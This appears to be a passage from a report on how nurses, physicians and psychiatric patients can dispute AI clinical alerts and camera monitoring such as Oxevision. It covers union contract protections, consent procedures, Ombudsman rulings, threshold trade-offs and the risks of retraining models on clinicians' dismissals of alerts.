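The hospital should therefore decide in advance what happens during the wait. In a case like Hart's, the nurse could take vital signs, draw blood and prepare the fluids, but wait to start them until a physician had seen the catheter. The physician would have to respond within minutes, because very low blood pressure is itself dangerous. If the physician doesn't answer, the call should pass automatically to someone else, so that the nurse doesn't have to choose between harming the patient and disobeying an instruction.

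An English hospital could let nurses also use the staff route under Martha's Rule when they disagree with an automated alert. This would cost little if such disputes are rare, but a small hospital may have no suitable clinician on duty overnight and might have to share one with nearby hospitals by video. Nobody seems to have tested whether having this route makes nurses more willing to disagree.

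### Keeping alert data out of performance reviews

The log used to review a silence also records who acknowledged each alert and how long they took. If managers use those times to rank nurses, nurses have a reason to acknowledge alerts quickly and agree with them. But if the hospital deletes the names, a reviewer can't find out who knew what about a patient who died.

A reasonable compromise is to restrict who can see the names and for what purpose. Patient-safety reviewers could see them when reviewing a particular case, while ward managers would receive only totals, such as the number of alerts dismissed each month. The hospital could make an exception for evidence of serious misconduct, such as a nurse recording examinations that never took place. It should also tell staff whenever somebody opens a named record, because many nurses already feel watched, and a promise they can't check will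 do little to reassure them.

A manager who sees only override totals may miss a nurse who needs training. The hospital could give such a nurse her own figures in confidence and let her decide whether to discuss them. That seems better than using override rates in appraisals, since a high rate could mean either poor judgement or a ward full of patients for whom the model works badly.

### Terms that unions have won

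The New York State Nurses Association says that the 2026 contracts at Montefiore and Mount Sinai all include safeguards against AI for the first time. Nurses at these two New York City hospital systems and at NewYork-Presbyterian went on strike on 12 January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that about 10,500 Montefiore and Mount Sinai nurses ratified the three-year contracts on 11 February. WABC's *Last of NYC's striking nurses to head back to work* (2026) reports that NewYork-Presbyterian nurses accepted their contract later that month, which ended the strike after 41 days.

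The World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to the union, gives the most specific account of the wording. WSWS (2026) reports that the NewYork-Presbyterian agreement lets a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation use clinical judgement, and complains that nothing in the agreement stops AI from eliminating jobs. If that is the whole clause, Hart could have cited a clause like it when the charge nurse said to follow the alert. It would be less useful to a nurse whose reasonable override turned out badly, unless the contract also rules out discipline. NYSNA's summary of a separate contract at NewYork-Presbyterian Brooklyn Methodist also mentions provisions to protect nurses' clinical judgement.

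Other contracts give nurses a say before a hospital introduces the technology. Pat Kane, NYSNA's executive director, writes that nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital won the right to review AI before it is introduced, the first such term in a New York nurses' contract. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* cites NNU as saying that the 2024 contract at Mission Hospital in North Carolina goes further and bars AI without union approval. The hospital did not comment.

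These rights differ a good deal in strength. Beebe's contract at UC Davis let her request a formal discussion before the BioButton arrived. She asked how the sensor would work on different body types and how quickly nurses had to respond to its alerts, and says managers had few clear answers. A right to discuss obliges the hospital to attend a meeting, while a right to approve lets nurses delay the system until they get an answer. But a right to approve also lets a union block a tool that would help patients, perhaps to protect jobs.

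Nurses at Munson Hospital in Michigan reached a tentative agreement in June 2026 that their union says includes guardrails around AI, according to Interlochen Public Radio's *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* (2026). One of their negotiators gave the example of a badly fitted blood pressure cuff whose reading enters the system before anyone checks it. A useful contract term would let nurses mark such a reading as doubtful before the model uses it. The hospital's chief nursing officer, who also took part in the negotiations, said AI could reduce the paperwork that contributes to burnout.

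Contracts protect staff better than a hospital's own policy because managers cannot withdraw the terms alone and a nurse can usually challenge discipline through a grievance procedure. But grievances take months, and contracts don't cover staff without a union. Terms that protect clinical judgement also don't prevent job cuts. The Real News Network's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them* reports that in May 2026, three months after the contract vote, Montefiore planned to eliminate 12 nursing posts in utilisation review, which checks whether care is necessary. None of the unions has published evidence on whether the new terms made nurses more willing to override an alert, and most of the contracts are too recent for such evidence.

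### Whether easier overrides let more errors through

A hospital manager could object that these protections will lead to patient deaths. Clinicians often reject true alerts. At the TREWS hospitals, they declined to confirm 29% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who had sepsis. They might reject more if nobody could punish them for it.

The objection is partly right. Suppose a hospital has 200 alerts, 30 of them for patients with sepsis. If staff must follow every alert, they treat all 200 patients, including 170 without sepsis. If overrides are protected, staff might dismiss 120 of the false alerts and four of the true ones, which spares 120 patients unnecessary treatment but delays it for four who need it. If a second clinician then checks the dismissed patients with the highest scores and recognises three of the four, only one patient with sepsis is still missed.

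Whether that is an improvement depends on what the protocol does to the 120. If it only requires a nurse to visit them, even one missed case of sepsis is probably too many. If it requires large volumes of fluid and several days of antibiotics, it will harm some of them. The hospital should therefore make it easy to decline a treatment that can do harm and harder to decline an examination. Such a rule would protect Hart's refusal, but not a nurse who refused to look at his patient.

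Strict rules may also prevent fewer overrides than managers think. If nurses respond to pressure with workarounds, as about half of those in the Black Book survey said they did, the hospital still has the errors but no record of them. A nurse who can disagree openly is more likely to tell a colleague about it, who may notice if she is wrong.

The objection is much weaker when a nurse acts on a concern and the system has not raised an alert. If she calls a physician to a patient with a low score and is wrong, the patient has had an unnecessary examination and the physician has lost some time. Hospitals can protect these challenges almost unconditionally, and could start with them if they are nervous about protecting other kinds.

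A hospital could test the effect of protecting staff who override alerts by introducing the protection on a few wards at a time, in random order, and comparing delayed sepsis treatment and unnecessary antibiotics before and after. It should not measure harm by the number of recorded dismissals, which may rise simply because nurses have begun to record dismissals they were already making.

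## Handling a patient's objection to being monitored

Psychiatric patients in England have often objected to Oxevision, a system made by LIO Health (formerly Oxehealth), because it monitors them through a camera in the bedroom. They object to the software itself, whereas a nurse who overrides an alert disputes one judgement and leaves the software running. Woodward reports in *NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring* that half of England's mental health trusts use Oxevision.

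### What the camera does

Oxevision takes its own measurements, whereas a sepsis model depends on those that staff have entered. An infrared camera near the ceiling follows the patient's movements, and software estimates pulse and breathing rate from the images. The software also alerts staff to activity that could mean distress or danger, such as spending a long time in the bathroom or leaving the room. Channel 4 News' *Why cameras in mental health bedrooms are under scrutiny* describes a staff screen that marks each bed green, yellow or red. When a nurse checks a patient's vital signs, a video of the patient appears for 15 seconds.

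Staff see only a short clip during a 15-second check, but the camera films day and night, and patients can easily confuse the two. A patient who agrees to the checks has not necessarily agreed to continuous filming. According to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*, a lawyer asked LIO's head of patient safety, Laura Cozens, in October 2025 whether filming a patient for 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, and she replied, "Possibly, yes."

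### The case for monitoring bedrooms

Odunlade, Pithouse and Hasler (2022) make the fullest safety case for monitoring in *Vision-based patient monitoring systems (VBPMS) in mental health wards*, written for the National Mental Health and Learning Disability Nurse Directors Forum. Bedrooms worry them most, because even a careful risk assessment can't predict everything a patient will do alone. They cite 1,109 suicides among psychiatric inpatients in the UK between 2009 and 2019, and about 34,000 reported falls from 110,000 admissions in 2015/16.

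Patients without a camera are still disturbed at night. Staff look in at least once an hour, and for some patients they keep the bedroom door open continuously. A camera lets a nurse check a patient's breathing without waking them, which is one reason trusts wanted cameras.

Another comparison, of death rates in mental health and general hospitals, is weaker evidence for giving psychiatric wards the monitors that general wards already have. In 2019/20, unexpected or unintended events caused one death per 2,700 bed days in mental health hospitals and one per 26,000 in general hospitals. The mental health figure represents 2,469 deaths in England in one year, while inpatient suicides across the whole UK averaged about 100 a year. Suicide can therefore explain only about one in 25 of those deaths, and the comparison doesn't show how many of the others a bedroom camera could have prevented.

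Williamson (2026), *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*, reports that LIO credits Oxevision with flagging 935 ligature incidents and 436 self-harm events on wards at one trust, Essex Partnership. Some of these alerts may well have saved lives. The counts don't show how many of the patients staff would have reached in time anyway, how many incidents the system missed, or how many false alerts it raised.

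A systematic review requested by NHS England concluded that current evidence doesn't support using surveillance technology to improve safety or care or to reduce costs on psychiatric wards. UA.News' *Families call for ban on cameras in England's psychiatric wards* reports Cozens's reply that the evidence should not be read as proof that Oxevision is ineffective or unsafe. She is right that weak evidence of benefit isn't evidence of harm, but a hospital needs evidence that filming helps before it films someone who has refused.

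### What patients object to

Bindmans' *Campaign group Stop Oxevision gives evidence to Lampard Inquiry* (2025) describes Stop Oxevision as a national network of current and former inpatients. The campaign wants trusts to stop using Oxevision cameras in bedrooms altogether. Patients have objected to being filmed in their only private space, and campaigners think staff rely on the system when they should be checking in person.

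Camera monitoring can worsen a patient's fear of being watched when that fear is part of their illness. Sophie Alderman, who was 27, died by suicide in an Essex hospital in August 2022 while Oxevision was monitoring her. Her mother, Tammy Smith, says Sophie was deeply uncomfortable with cameras and feared that people were spying on her. Smith also says there is no clear record that Sophie understood or agreed to the camera in her room.

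An NHS worker whom Channel 4 News calls Loretta raised concerns about consent when her workplace introduced Oxevision. A year later she was detained as a patient, and she says staff used the system although she refused. She moved her mattress into the bathroom, where the camera couldn't film her, and slept under a shower that came on every couple of hours. This is her account alone, but it suggests that a patient who hides from an unwanted camera may be harder to keep safe than one who has agreed to checks at the door.

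Camden and Islington, a London trust, tried a camera system on a 12-bed women's ward, and a formal complaint about it reached the press in 2021. The trust admitted that it had introduced the system badly and that the patients' concerns were valid. The complaint led the Nurse Directors Forum to set up the national working group that produced the 2022 report. Oxehealth's UK managing director was a member, although the group excluded the company from some sensitive discussions.

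### An objection under the 2022 flowchart

The forum's *Ward consent process* is a template that trusts could adopt. It works as follows.

1. On admission, staff explain the system to the patient in speech and in writing. They switch the camera on at the same time.
2. If the patient or a relative objects, staff record the objection and tell the responsible clinician, who is in charge of the patient's treatment, within 24 hours.
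3. The clinical team meets within 72 hours. It considers the objection as part of the patient's risk assessment, establishes whether the patient has *capacity* (the legal ability to make this decision), and recommends whether to keep the camera on.
4. If the patient has capacity, staff discuss the decision with them and record it. If not, staff hold a *best interests* meeting with the patient and a relative, carer or advocate.
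5. Staff keep the camera on or switch it off.
6. The team discusses the camera again at each weekly review. A patient can object later, or ask staff to switch it back on.

Suppose a woman arrives on a Friday and objects to the camera at seven that evening. The responsible clinician might not hear about it until Saturday evening, and the team might not meet until Monday evening. The camera stays on in the meantime, so it would film her for three nights. If the team decides that she lacks capacity, the camera stays on until the best interests meeting, for which the flowchart sets no deadline.

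The procedure works fairly well as a way to contest monitoring. A particular clinician has to hear about the objection, and the team has to meet by a deadline and has the power to change the outcome. Many bedside alerts come with weaker provisions for objecting. But the procedure is a poor way to refuse monitoring. A patient with capacity can normally decline a blood test without giving a reason, whereas under the flowchart her refusal only starts a discussion, and the team makes the decision even if nobody doubts her capacity. She has to win an argument about risk against people who believe the camera might save her life. A patient who agrees at first and later changes her mind has to go through the same meeting.

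Odunlade and colleagues call this model *implicit consent* and report that most trusts with the system used some form of it. They also describe an *explicit consent* model, in which the camera stays off until the patient agrees, and they decline to recommend either. They worry that if patients can choose, some may switch the system off, which would make it much less effective and patients less safe. They add that staff might overlook rooms where the camera is off, especially after a shift change or when a new patient moves in.

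Staff could easily overlook a room where the patient has refused camera monitoring, because they get no alerts when the camera is off, just as they get none when a monitored patient is safely asleep. A hospital can prevent this without filming everyone, by showing unmonitored rooms clearly on the staff screen and resetting each camera when a patient leaves. It is harder to judge how much safety a patient gives up by refusing, because that depends on how well the system works.

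### What national guidance now requires

In February 2025, NHS England published *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, which differ from the forum's implicit model.

| | Implicit consent, 2022 | Explicit consent, 2022 | NHS England, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On admission | Camera on | Camera off until the patient agrees | Staff must seek consent |
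| Patient lacks capacity | Best interests meeting, with the camera on meanwhile | Existing clinical practice | A parent, attorney or court-appointed deputy decides, or otherwise a best interests process |
| Patient changes their mind | Back to the team meeting | Can withdraw at any time | The care plan must explain how to withdraw |
| Same setting for the whole ward | Yes, apart from agreed exceptions | No | Never |

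The principles also require staff to assess capacity at the time of the decision and to ask again if the patient's condition changes. A man who was too ill to decide on Monday may be able to decide on Thursday, so a best interests decision made on Monday doesn't settle the matter for the rest of his stay. He should receive a copy of the part of his care plan that explains why staff are using the camera and when they will review its use, so that he has specific reasons to dispute.

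NHS England's principles are less clear about a patient with capacity who refuses a camera that staff think is essential. Staff must always seek consent, but the principles don't state that they must accept a refusal. NHS England was firmer in its statement to Woodward, saying that trusts should use such systems only with "patient and family consent in place". But a relative's agreement shouldn't be necessary when the patient is an adult with capacity, and it shouldn't override her refusal.

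The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health services in England, asks its inspectors in the guide *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services* (updated August 2025) to check that each monitored patient has an individual care plan or risk assessment, that staff are trained, and that the camera hasn't replaced in-person care. The ward must also have visible signs with the contact details of whoever is in charge of the surveillance. An inspector won't settle an individual patient's objection, but the patient can use these details to contact the person in charge.

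The CQC looks for consent or a best interests assessment when patients are not detained. For detained patients, it expects providers only to follow the Mental Health Act's code of practice and consider the patients' views. A hospital that considers a detained patient's objection but leaves the camera on could therefore satisfy an inspector while falling short of NHS England's principles.

### Miss B's complaint

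In 2026 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints that the NHS has not resolved, partly upheld a complaint from a woman known as Miss B. She had entered an Essex Partnership ward in October 2021, and at first a member of staff stayed with her all the time. When she was later allowed to be alone in her room, staff still came in while she showered, told her how many minutes she had been there, and asked her to hurry because they were "getting loads of alerts".

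One patient told Woodward that nobody asked for her consent, that staff contradicted one another about whether the camera recorded her, and that they refused to switch it off when she asked. She stayed for another five or six months and says she was the most unwell she had ever been.

Williamson lists four failings that the Ombudsman found. The trust had not

- sought Miss B's consent;
- given her adequate information about the system;
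- switched the camera off when she asked;
- kept sufficient records of how it was using the system in her care.

The Ombudsman also found that Oxevision had worsened the patient's anxiety, vulnerability and fear. Staff had not recorded why they thought she needed the camera, so she could not challenge their reason on the ward, and the Ombudsman could not judge whether it was a good one.

Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) dates the Ombudsman's order to March 2026, and Williamson dates the decision to April. Both dates are about four and a half years after Miss B entered the ward and probably about four years after she left. Neither account gives the date of her complaint, so some of that time may have passed before she made it. To help her as a patient, a ruling would have had to come within months.

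Essex Partnership apologised and had to pay her £925. She spent five or six months on the ward after asking staff to switch the camera off, so the payment came to between £5 and £6 a day. That is too little to deter a trust by itself, but the Ombudsman also required the trust to change its policy, which had a larger effect.

### From asking for consent to opting in

Zephan Trent, a director at Essex Partnership, told a public inquiry into deaths under mental health services in Essex (the Lampard Inquiry) that staff now actively sought consent, according to the BBC's *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system*. But a 2025 audit found only "limited assurance" that the trust's consent arrangements were working.

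After the Ombudsman's decision, the trust carried out a rapid review, considered pausing Oxevision, and chose to continue with new controls. Stop Oxevision reports, citing the board's minutes, that the system is now off by default and that staff activate it only if the patient gives informed consent. Miss B's complaint could not get her own camera switched off, but it helped to change the default for later patients. A patient in Essex who says nothing should now have the camera off, whereas under the 2022 flowchart it would have stayed on.

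Even under a better policy, somebody has to set each camera correctly. Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* (2026) describes an internal report at one trust, which found that cameras' on/off settings did not match patients' consent "in most cases". Some patients did not know about the cameras. A ward manager could check for mismatches in a few minutes each week by comparing the list of active cameras with the consent forms. The trust should report cameras that are off despite consent as well as those that are on without it, because patients who wanted monitoring and aren't getting it also have reason to complain.

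Rachel Harger, a solicitor who represents Stop Oxevision, argues that consent can't justify a monitoring system that has no clear clinical reason, because patients can only give meaningful consent to something that is already justified. This is a good argument against a trust that treats a signature as the only safeguard. It is a weaker argument for removing every camera. Some patients at Camden and Islington spoke well of the system, and a patient who has slept badly for a week may prefer it to having a torch shone through the door. Whether her choice is sensible depends on how well the camera works, and the evidence of benefit is thin.

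### Alerts that nobody answered

A team that keeps a camera on against a patient's wishes is relying on staff to answer the camera's alerts. Inquest evidence shows that they sometimes haven't. Elise Sebastian, who was 16, died in 2021 at a unit in Colchester run by Essex Partnership. Staff muted and ignored her alert and left her unattended for 28 minutes, according to pharmacy.biz's report of the inquest. Sophie Alderman's mother also describes an alert that no one answered.

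The inquiry has heard that Oxevision was mentioned in the inquests into four deaths. UA.News reports that five patients at Essex Partnership died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years while the system was monitoring them. Briefly's *Concerns over monitoring system used by mental health trusts* adds that inquests cited altered settings and muted alerts.

LIO could fairly reply that in Elise Sebastian's case the software raised an alert and staff did not respond as they should have. But an alert protects a patient only if staff act on it, and the hospital is responsible for making sure they do. If false alerts from the shower are common, as Miss B's account suggests, staff have a reason to start muting them, and alarm fatigue may lead them to ignore true alerts too.

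None of this proves that Oxevision causes deaths, since the inquests concern only patients who died, and psychiatric inpatients also die in rooms without cameras. But a patient can usefully ask at the team meeting how quickly staff on this ward answered alerts last month, especially at night, and whether anyone can mute them. If nobody knows, the team has not measured the benefit it is weighing against a definite loss of privacy.

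In October 2026, lawyers for bereaved families asked the inquiry's chair, Kate Lampard, to recommend a halt before her final report, which Woodward says is not expected until 2028. Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* reports that she would make interim recommendations if she found an urgent risk to patients, and that the evidence is relevant to wards across the country.

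### What stops an objection from succeeding

A patient detained in hospital cannot refuse monitoring in the simplest way, by leaving. The Mental Health Act also lets hospitals give detained patients some treatment for mental disorder without their consent. A trust might argue that monitoring is part of that treatment, while a patient could reply that filming her all night is surveillance and needs its own justification. She may also be afraid that objecting will make her seem uncooperative, because the same clinicians often decide on her leave, her medication and the camera.

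Staff may wrongly doubt a patient's capacity when she objects to monitoring. To have capacity, a person must be able to understand and remember the relevant information, weigh it and communicate a choice. Staff told Miss B contradictory things about recording, so any confusion she showed would have been partly their fault. A fear of being filmed can also look like a symptom in someone with paranoia, although in this case there is a camera. An assessor should first give the patient accurate information, in writing if possible, and then ask what she thinks the system does. If she describes it correctly and still doesn't want it, her illness may explain how strongly she feels, but that doesn't mean she lacks capacity.

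A patient who succeeds in having a camera turned off may like the alternative no better. Staff may open her door every hour, or sit with her all night if they think the risk is high. A short-staffed ward may not be able to do either reliably. NHS England forbids trusts from using technology as a substitute for staff time with patients, so a trust shouldn't answer an objection by saying that it has nobody to do the checks. It should tell the patient exactly what will replace the camera before she decides.

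A patient may also struggle to find anyone with the authority to change the whole system. The CQC inspects services, but a separate agency regulates medical devices, and the Information Commission, which replaced the Information Commissioner's Office on 30 September 2026, oversees personal data. LIO says it supports explicit consent but leaves use of the system to hospitals. Brenda Campbell, a barrister for some of the families, told the inquiry that no regulator had accepted responsibility. If a patient wants one camera turned off that night, the responsible clinician is still the right person to ask, and an independent advocate can help her do it.

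### Disputing what the camera reported

Switching the camera off stops new readings but doesn't correct old ones. Suppose the system records that a man spent 40 minutes in the bathroom at three in the morning. A nurse writes "possible self-harm risk, poor sleep" in his notes, and the team later cites the entry when it refuses him leave. He says he was reading there because the camera kept him awake. Even if his objection to the camera succeeds, the team might still refuse him leave because of that entry.

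A patient who objects to being flagged for self-harm risk because of the time he spent in the bathroom is disputing both the time and the risk, and these need different evidence. Staff could check the measured time against the system's records or a nurse's own observation. The risk is an interpretation, which he can only answer by explaining what he was doing and persuading someone to believe him. If he disputes a live reading, such as his breathing rate, he can ask a nurse to count his breaths.

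Video might settle some disputes, but a patient can't count on using it. Odunlade and colleagues recommend that trusts limit identifiable video to investigations of incidents in which a patient died or came to serious harm. This limit would protect privacy, and most patients would probably welcome it, but a trust that followed it would not use the footage to settle a dispute about a night without such an incident.

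The 2022 flowchart covers only whether the camera stays on, and NHS England's principles contain no procedure for disputing a reading. The principles do require trusts to tell patients how their data will be used and what rights they have over it. The nearest formal route is data protection law, which allows the patient to ask for a copy of the entry and to have factual errors corrected. A quicker route is the weekly team review, where he can ask the team to record his explanation beside the entry so that the next person who considers his leave reads both. If the team refuses, he can complain to the trust.

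A trust could also make camera readings easier for patients to challenge. It could instruct staff to tell the patient what a reading was, and ask whether there is another explanation, before using it in a decision about leave, observation or medication.

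## Reviewing challenges together and changing the system

When a physician dismisses one alert, or a patient persuades a team to correct one camera reading, the system stays the same for everyone else. Someone has to review many challenges together to change it.

Suppose a hospital laboratory starts reporting lactate in different units, and the monitoring model does not convert them. A healthy value of 1.5 now reaches the model as 13.5. That night, three wards each get a sepsis alert for a patient who looks well. A different physician correctly dismisses each alert, without knowing about the other two. Anyone who read the three dismissals together the next morning would probably find the fault in minutes.

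### Collecting and sorting the challenges

Records of challenges are likely to be held in different departments. The model's software stores dismissals, the outreach team logs escalation calls, and the safety office receives incident reports. The hospital needs to combine them in one list, with the time, score, threshold and model version beside each challenge. Some challenges will still be missing because people fear blame.

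*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) adapts the hospital morbidity and mortality conference to AI tools. In these conferences, clinicians review deaths and complications to find out what went wrong. Under the paper's framework, investigators record who owns the AI tool, what the hospital approved it for, how staff actually used it, whether its data were missing or out of date, and whether existing checks should have caught the problem. If they can't reconstruct the event, for example because a log is missing, they have to consider whether that is itself a weakness in the institution rather than simply close the case.

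Investigators also note whether the hospital can fix the problem itself or needs the vendor. That depends mostly on the cause.

| What the challenges have in common | Likely remedy | Who can usually make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, late or missing inputs | Repair the data feed or the measuring routine | Ward manager, laboratory or IT department |
| Alerts that reached nobody | Repair the notification | IT department |
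| Staff accept the diagnosis but not the treatment | Rewrite the protocol | Senior physicians and nurses |
| Many false alerts, or missed patients who scored just below the threshold | Move the threshold | A hospital committee |
| Poor results for one kind of patient at any threshold | Retrain or replace the model | The maker, or the hospital if it built the model |
| The maker withholds logs or refuses a repair | Renegotiate or end the contract | Executives and lawyers |

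The threshold is often the easiest of these to change, so a committee may change it even when something else caused the problem. Raising the threshold would do little about the lactate fault, because a value of 13.5 could push a patient over almost any threshold. It would also hide true alerts on every ward.

*Nurse and Other Healthcare Managers' Experiences and Recommendations for Patient Incident Reporting* reports that some managers wanted AI to group similar incidents because people often classify them inconsistently. A hospital can check for this problem by having two people separately sort the same 50 challenges. If they agree on only 30, the categories need rewriting before anyone counts the challenges in each one.

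### Who decides, and who hears about it

A committee needs members who know how alerts arrive during clinical work. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, Hagland (2026) interviews Goettl, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise. Goettl distinguishes nurses who are experts in clinical software from those who are experts in clinical work, and says a hospital needs both. He wants a triage nurse involved if a hospital is redesigning its emergency department. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Scientific American that he first staffed his data science team with doctors and no nurses, until the chief nursing officer objected. A committee that meets during the day should also hear from night staff.

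Some decisions can't wait for a meeting. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the American patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, argues that health systems should decide who has authority over a tool before introducing it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides that authority into overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to bring back. On the night of the lactate fault, each physician could dismiss an alert, but perhaps nobody on duty could switch off the model.

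Suspending a model stops true alerts as well as false ones, so the person who suspends it should tell every affected ward, and nurses should go back to calculating early warning scores by hand. Before turning the model back on, someone should check that it gives sensible scores for a sample of patients whose correct lactate values are known. A drill would show whether the night staff know whom to ring.

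The hospital should then tell the people who raised the problem what it did. A useful reply to the three physicians might read: "The alert you dismissed on Tuesday used a lactate value in the wrong units. We corrected the feed at 11 a.m. on Wednesday and checked the other patients it affected." If the hospital refuses to make a change, it should explain why so that the challenger can respond. Relatives are easier to forget than staff because they have usually left by the time a committee meets, so whoever logs an escalation call should ask whether the caller wants to hear about later changes.

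### Three systems that changed

After hearing from clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team, the TREWS developers changed their sepsis alerts to appear only once a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. The rollout gave them time to gather feedback. Henry and colleagues report that the system ran only in the emergency department from November 2017 to March 2018, while the deployment team refined the model and the workflow. Team members also attended staff meetings and met individual users on request.

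Henry and colleagues think the delay probably helped clinicians trust the system. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of TREWS alerts, compared with response rates of 6% to 45% for most such systems in research cited in the paper. But nobody compared TREWS with a version that raised its alerts sooner, so the delay's contribution is unknown. Henry and colleagues also did not count patients whom an earlier alert would have helped, so the extent of any harm from the delay is unknown too.

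UCSF Health, a hospital system in San Francisco, changed a much simpler rule. Its pulse oximeters sounded an alarm whenever a patient's oxygen saturation fell below 92%, an average of 58 times per patient per day. A team of nurses, physicians and quality specialists found that in 70% of these alarms, saturation never fell below 88%, and that half of the alarms resolved within 30 seconds. The team lowered the limit to 88%. Wendy Horton, a UCSF executive, writes in Becker's Hospital Review that alarms fell by 70% and that waiting for 88% delayed detection by only 11 seconds.

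The team predicts a 70% reduction, to about 17 alarms per patient per day, because a reading that never reaches 88% can't trigger an alarm under the new limit. This analysis doesn't show whether patients are equally safe. UCSF began with two units, audited charts to confirm that orders used the new limit, and tracked escalations and harm. When Horton wrote, UCSF was already extending the change but was still watching whether patients' outcomes improved.

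The 11 seconds are reassuring for patients whose oxygen keeps falling. A patient who stays at 90% for three hours would have set off the old alarm but never sets off the new one. For some people with chronic lung disease 90% is normal, but for others it is an early sign of pneumonia. The change also affects patients differently if the oximeter is biased. If it reads four points too high for a patient with dark skin, the old alarm would have sounded when her true saturation fell below 88%, but the new one sounds only below 84%. UCSF could check for this bias by comparing oximeter readings with arterial blood samples in patients of different skin colours.

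The UC Davis hospital introduced the BioButton, the chest sensor that nurse Melissa Beebe found vague, on its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023, but later stopped using it. Managers had told nurses that it could help detect bleeding strokes early. Beebe objected that the sensor tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, which change late in such a stroke, and could not detect slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty rousing the patient.

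UC Davis stopped using the BioButton after a pilot of about a year. Beebe says this was because nurses were noticing the sickest patients' decline much faster than the device did. The hospital told Scientific American that it had run the device alongside existing monitors and that its alerts offered no clear advantage over them. These explanations are consistent, but neither establishes that the nurses' objections caused the decision, and neither includes figures. Because UC Davis had kept its existing monitors running, it could compare the device with them and stop using it without leaving patients unmonitored.

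### What a higher threshold costs

In most hospitals, the dispute will be about moving a threshold rather than removing a device. Suppose a hypothetical hospital has 2,000 patients in a month, 100 of whom develop sepsis, and a committee considers raising the threshold from 25 to 30.

| | Threshold 25 | Threshold 30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| False alerts | 340 | 200 | −140 |
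| Septic patients without an alert | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Precision | 15% | 20% | +5 points |

The hospital avoids 14 false alerts for each additional patient the system misses. If each false alert takes 15 minutes, staff save 35 hours a month. Staff may recognise some of the ten newly missed patients anyway, but the others will receive treatment later.

The change could still help patients overall if staff answer the remaining alerts faster. At the TREWS hospitals, clinicians evaluated 53% of alerts within an hour. At that rate, staff would answer about 32 of the 60 true alerts within an hour. With 50 true alerts, they would have to answer 64% within an hour to reach the same number of patients. The committee can test this by trying the new threshold on a few wards for three months. If the share answered within an hour stays near 53%, staff will be reaching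 fewer patients with true alerts in that time than before the change.

The average change in sensitivity can hide a much larger drop for some patients. Suppose 20 of the 100 septic patients have weakened immune systems, and that they score lower because many of them don't develop a fever. The model catches 10 of these 20 at the old threshold and four at the new one. Its sensitivity for them falls from 50% to 20%, while its sensitivity for the other 80 falls only from about 63% to 58%.

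The patients who lose out when the threshold is raised are also the least likely to complain. Hospital staff could record a dismissal for each of the 340 false alerts. English hospitals receive fewer than one Martha's Rule call for every 1,200 admissions, so 2,000 patients might produce one or two calls, and the relatives who make them don't know what the score was. A committee that only counts challenges will therefore nearly always find more reason to raise the threshold than to lower it.

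For this reason, the committee should include people who can speak for patients the system missed, such as a former patient whose sepsis was recognised late, or a bereaved relative. Before any vote, the hospital should use its audit of patients without an alert to estimate how many more patients in each group the system will miss after the change, and give these members the estimate. They should be able to postpone the vote until they have it, and to insist on a date for reviewing the result.

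Committee members who have lost a relative to a missed case may always want a lower alert threshold, and too many false alerts lead to alarm fatigue. This risk is a reason not to give these members a veto, but the nurses and physicians on the committee also have an interest in the result.

Sometimes no alert threshold is acceptable, and the hospital needs to replace the model or stop using it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a validation at a large academic centre in which the original Epic sepsis model missed two-thirds of septic patients and still raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. The model would have missed more patients with a higher threshold and raised more alerts with a lower one.

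### Why dismissals make poor training labels

To retrain a model, developers need thousands of past patients labeled as septic or not. Clinicians' responses to alerts are quicker to collect than expert chart reviews, but a dismissal records only one person's decision at one moment. Clinicians at the TREWS hospitals were more likely to dismiss true alerts in the evening and at night, so some labels reflect the shift. Others reflect haste, if dismissing an alert is quicker than completing the paperwork. Labels also depend on rank, because if a nurse suspects sepsis and the physician dismisses the alert, only the physician's opinion becomes the label.

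A model retrained on these mistakes can stop sending alerts for similar patients. Suppose that 200 night-time alerts in a year concern patients without a fever, and that 40 of these patients have sepsis. Physicians confirm 20 of those 40 alerts and wrongly dismiss the other 20. They also confirm 10 alerts for patients without sepsis and correctly dismiss the other 150. The true risk in this group is 40 in 200, or 20%, but the risk calculated from the physicians' labels is 30 in 200, or 15%.

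If the alert threshold is a risk of 18%, a model retrained on these labels will stop raising alerts for such patients. Before the retraining, physicians overlooked 20 septic patients. Afterwards, the model raises no alerts for any of the 40, including the 20 whose sepsis physicians used to confirm. Without alerts, physicians no longer give feedback on patients like these, so further retraining on dismissals can't correct the error.

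Developers could instead use what later happened to the patient, but alerts distort outcomes too. In an example from *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure in a patient with sepsis, a clinician responds with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure never falls. The records then show a high score with no event, which looks like a false alert. If developers retrain on that outcome, the model may learn to give low scores to the patients it helped. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* warns that alerts from Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model used in an emergency department, may also prompt treatment for patients who never develop sepsis, and that any retraining must account for this.

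Dismissals are more useful for choosing which charts to review than as training labels. Physicians who can't see the original answer could read a sample of dismissed alerts, confirmed alerts and patients without an alert, and developers could train on their judgements. This costs more, and the reviewers will still disagree about some patients. When a dismissal cites a wrong input, staff can correct the input without any retraining.

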